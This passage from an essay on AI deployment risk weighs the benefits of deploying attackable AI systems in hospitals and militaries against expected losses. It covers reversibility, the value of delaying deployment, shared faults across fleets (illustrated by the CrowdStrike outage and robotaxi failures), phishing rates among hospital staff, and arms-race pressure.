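As an invented example, suppose b = 100 and L = 10,000, both in thousands of dollars, with p = 0.05 and s = 0.4. If each hospital can undo 90% of the damage by, for example, recalling payments and restoring records from backups, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.4 × 10,000 × 0.1 = 20. This is less than b, so deployment is worthwhile. If the hospitals can't undo any of the damage, the expected loss is 200 and deployment isn't worthwhile, even though the model is equally easy to fool in both cases.

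| Share of the loss that hospitals can undo (r) | Expected loss when p = 5% | Deployment pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 100 | 5% |
| 90% | 20 | 25% |
| 99% | 2 | any value |

In the last row, deployment pays even if an attack is certain, because the loss would then be only 40.

The value of r depends on the action and on how soon someone notices. A bank can usually return a payment it is still holding, but nobody can make a leaked diagnosis secret again. An average r across everything a system does is misleading because an attacker can choose an irreversible action. A hospital should therefore apply the formula separately to each power it gives the system. For example, it might let an assistant draft prescriptions but not send them.

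### What waiting has to achieve

If the hospital waits a year to deploy, it loses that year's benefit. If the benefit of deploying now already exceeds the expected losses, waiting is better only if it lowers p, s or L, or raises r, by enough to make up for the lost year. With r at 90%, the hospital gains 80 a year after expected losses, or 400 over five years. If it waited a year and the delay eliminated the risk completely, it would gain 100 in each of the remaining four years, for the same total of 400.

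With r at zero, the hospital would lose 100 a year on average by deploying now, so it should wait. But waiting helps only if something brings the expected loss below 100, such as cutting p, s or L by more than half.

The five-year comparison assumes that a hospital that deploys early is stuck with the weaker system. If it could install the improvement after a year, deploying now would bring in 80 in the first year and 400 over the next four, for a total of 480. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models this choice for companies and finds that faster AI progress can strengthen the case for waiting when an installed system captures little of the improvement. In the simplest version, where companies learn nothing from use, this happens when the chance that later deployment will be profitable exceeds the share of progress that the installed system captures. Tewari, a venture investor,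 modelled profits rather than attacks, but the reasoning also applies to robustness, because a hospital that can easily replace the model inside its system has less reason to wait for a better one.

In economics, quasi-option value is the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. The OECD credits the idea to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. It requires uncertainty, an action that is hard to reverse and an opportunity to learn, so delaying deployment for a year has no quasi-option value if nobody tests the system during that time.

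Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a disaster may reveal that a technology is harmful, and some of the industries using it may be unable to switch back. Society becomes more confident that the technology is safe with each year that passes without a disaster, so it should adopt the technology gradually, starting where the damage would be smallest. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster progress can even justify slower adoption.

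That model assumes that society learns about the danger simply as time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms appear only when people use a technology. Suppose a system brings a benefit of 100 a year and has a 40% chance of also causing damage of 300 a year. The first year loses 20 on average. If that year reveals whether the system is harmful, and users can stop if it is, the second year gains 60 on average, which more than makes up for the first year's loss. If they can't stop, the second year loses another 20 on average.

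In both models, a year without attacks counts as evidence that the risk is lower, but that evidence is weaker when an attacker may be holding back. Red-teaming can provide some of the missing evidence before deployment, which is a reason to wait, though developers can only learn what real attackers try once the system is in use.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two ways of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. They prove that a regulator who doesn't know what a company knows can get the best worst-case result by capping how much the technology may expand in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. For the hospitals, the cap might be 20 installations in the first year, so that the first successful attack could reach only those 20.

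Knowledge gained during a delay can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of pauses in AI development, includes a case in which only half of safety knowledge survives each unit of progress in capability. A hospital that waits would therefore do well to work on measures that will still be useful with the next model, such as backups and narrower permissions.

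### One fault in many places

The share s is easy to underestimate, because average accident rates are poor evidence of the risk of common-mode failures. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals fail each year, and the rate soon becomes obvious. Now suppose the hospitals share one flaw that has a 1% chance each year of disabling all of them. The long-run average is still ten failures a year, but there is a 95% chance of none in the first five years. The harm per hospital would also be greater, because hospitals couldn't send patients to their neighbours if those had failed too.

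A faulty software update in 2024 showed how far one mistake can spread. CrowdStrike makes security software that many companies and hospitals use. On 19 July it released an update with 21 data fields to software that expected 20, and the computers crashed (CrowdStrike, *Executive Summary*, 2024). The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes (CrowdStrike, *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*, 2024), but by then it had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of Windows machines (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, 2024).

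In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned hospital networks from outside and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. At least 239 of the affected services dealt directly with patient care, including access to scans and monitoring of unborn babies. Staff had to repair each computer by hand. Of the services whose recovery the researchers timed, most were back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The researchers didn't measure whether patients were harmed.

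The new type of update had passed a stress test in March, and its first four releases had worked as expected. CrowdStrike lists those successes among its reasons for trusting the fifth release, which failed. The case is useful evidence about s and recovery time, but not about p, because there was no attack and a review found that attackers could not have exploited the bug.

CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages, so that a faulty one should reach fewer customers. If AI developers repair a vulnerable model this way, the last customers to receive the repair remain exposed to the attack for longer. Sending the repair to everyone at once avoids that delay, but a mistake in it can then disable every copy.

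AI systems in a fleet have also failed at the same time. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, and police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. China then suspended new permits for driverless cars nationwide (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*), so Baidu's failure also affected other companies.

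A fleet of self-driving cars can have a better average safety record than human drivers even if every car has the same fault. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites research in which Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage, and 92% fewer for injuries, than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. Yet in June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 incidents in which its cars drove into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator said all the recalled cars had the fault. Cars rarely meet closed construction zones, so a fault that appears only there barely changes the average. An attacker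 who discovered such a fault could try to trigger it in many places on the same day.

Buying models from several companies may protect against attacks less than expected. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that many agents will run on a few similar models, because only wealthy companies can afford to build the best ones. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weaker models from the same company. That study covered trading rather than attacks, but attacks that beat the strongest model in the 2025 prompt-injection competition often worked on its rivals too.

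*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that using one algorithm everywhere is less harmful than critics suppose, partly because a single system can combine several algorithms and perform at least as well as using them separately. The combined system could be harder to attack if a message had to fool most of its algorithms. But if every hospital used the same system, a message that fooled it at one hospital would still fool it at the others.

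### How often people fall for deception

Losses from AI matter only to the extent that they exceed the losses people would have caused. Suppose phishing, in which fraudsters send deceptive messages, already costs each hospital 50 a year through the staff whose work the AI would take over. An expected loss of 200 from the AI would then add only 150, which exceeds the benefit of 100 by 50 rather than by 100. If the AI only assisted those staff and they kept reading the same messages, the hospital could suffer both losses.

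Hospital staff are fairly easy to fool. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of a large Californian health system in 2023. The employer sent each of them a simulated phishing email every month for eight months and counted a click on its link as a failure. In the median exercise, 10% failed, and 56% failed at least once. Training the people who clicked reduced the average failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points.

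The failure rate also depended heavily on the message. A fake password notice fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about holiday policy fooled 30.8%. The study's Black Hat slides, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, sum this up as "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" In tests on AI models, the failure rate likewise depends on who chooses the attacks. The phishing figures exaggerate the danger from ordinary phishing because the employer had set its email filters to let the messages through, and a click is only the first step towards a loss.

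People vary much more than copies of a model. Even the most effective message fooled less than a third of the staff, and only one employee failed every exercise. This variety limits the total a fraudster can steal by taking a little from each victim.

But variety is a disadvantage when an attacker needs to fool only one target. If one stolen password opens the whole network, and each of 20 employees has an independent 10% chance of falling for a phishing message, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will. If 20 identical assistants resist the same message, the attack fails. Replacing people with a robust model could make this kind of break-in less likely, even though a weakness shared by every copy would be more dangerous in a fraud that targets thousands of accounts.

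Human mistakes also tend to spread more slowly. In the phishing study, 9.7% of staff had clicked after the first month, and it took seven more months and a variety of messages to reach 56%. This is partly because the messages went out monthly, while a real attacker could send them every day. Still, a fraudster often has to adapt a message to a new workplace, and employees can warn one another. Criminals can now use AI to tailor messages quickly, so this advantage may shrink.

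### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats p and L as independent, but attackers prefer valuable targets. If doubling the possible loss also doubles the chance of an attack, the expected loss quadruples. For the same reason, p can rise as more hospitals install a system, because one working attack is then worth more to attackers. A hospital that considers only its own costs and benefits will overlook the risk it adds for the others.

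Nobody can estimate p well. Laboratory attack rates don't account for how many people will try, how skilled they are or how long they will persist, and public incident reports omit attacks nobody noticed. Suppose experts can say only that p is between 1% and 20%. If hospitals can undo none of the damage, the expected loss is between 40 and 800, so the experts can't say whether deployment is worthwhile. If hospitals can undo 90% of the damage, the expected loss is between 4 and 80, and deployment is worthwhile across the whole range. People who disagree about how robust a model is may therefore still agree on deploying it where its mistakes are easy to reverse.

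A record without attacks is little help when the damage from one would be permanent. The hospitals would need nearly 120 years without an attack to be 95% confident that p is below the required 2.5% a year, even if attackers never improved. They would instead have to rely on red-teaming and on physical or software limits to the damage.

The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Suppose the system's supplier receives the whole benefit of 100 but bears a tenth of the losses, while patients bear the rest. With r at zero, the expected loss is 20 for the supplier and 200 for society as a whole, so the supplier will want to deploy a system that does more harm than good. Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies in this position adopt new technology too fast. They find that industry-specific taxes could correct this. Where such taxes are not feasible, a regulator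 could ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough, which would help but usually fall short of the ideal result.

### When a rival is moving fast

Advocates of rapid military deployment can reply that the benefit b isn't fixed, because the harm from going without a system depends on what a rival has. In the invented example with r at zero, deployment has a benefit of 100 and an expected loss of 200. If a rival's progress adds 150 to the harm from going without the system, the benefit rises to 250 and exceeds the expected loss. On this argument, a country could reasonably accept a weakness during an arms race that it would reject in peacetime.

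But the rival is also the most likely attacker, so it can raise p as well as b. If its efforts raised p from 5% to 20%, the expected loss would be 800, far more than the new benefit. Competition therefore strengthens the case for speed only when it increases the benefit by more than it increases the expected loss.

The likely timing of an attack makes the trade-off worse for weapons. A hospital system can produce benefits for years before anyone attacks it, and those benefits remain if it later fails. A weapon is useful mostly in a war or a crisis, which is also when an enemy would use an attack it had saved. If the attack works, the army may suffer the loss and miss most of the weapon's benefit.

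A rival's speed also matters less if its systems are fragile. An army that learned how to mislead those systems might gain more than one that rushed to deploy equally fragile ones. But an army can't be sure that it will find such a weakness or that the rival won't fix it first.

The argument from competition is strongest for systems that an enemy can hardly influence and whose mistakes people can correct, such as software that schedules aircraft maintenance from an air force's own records. It is weakest for a targeting system that every unit shares, because the enemy controls much of what that system sees and nobody can undo a missile strike. Commanders can reduce the danger by keeping older equipment and training crews to fight without the AI. This costs money, but it lowers L and gives the enemy less reason to prepare an attack on the system.
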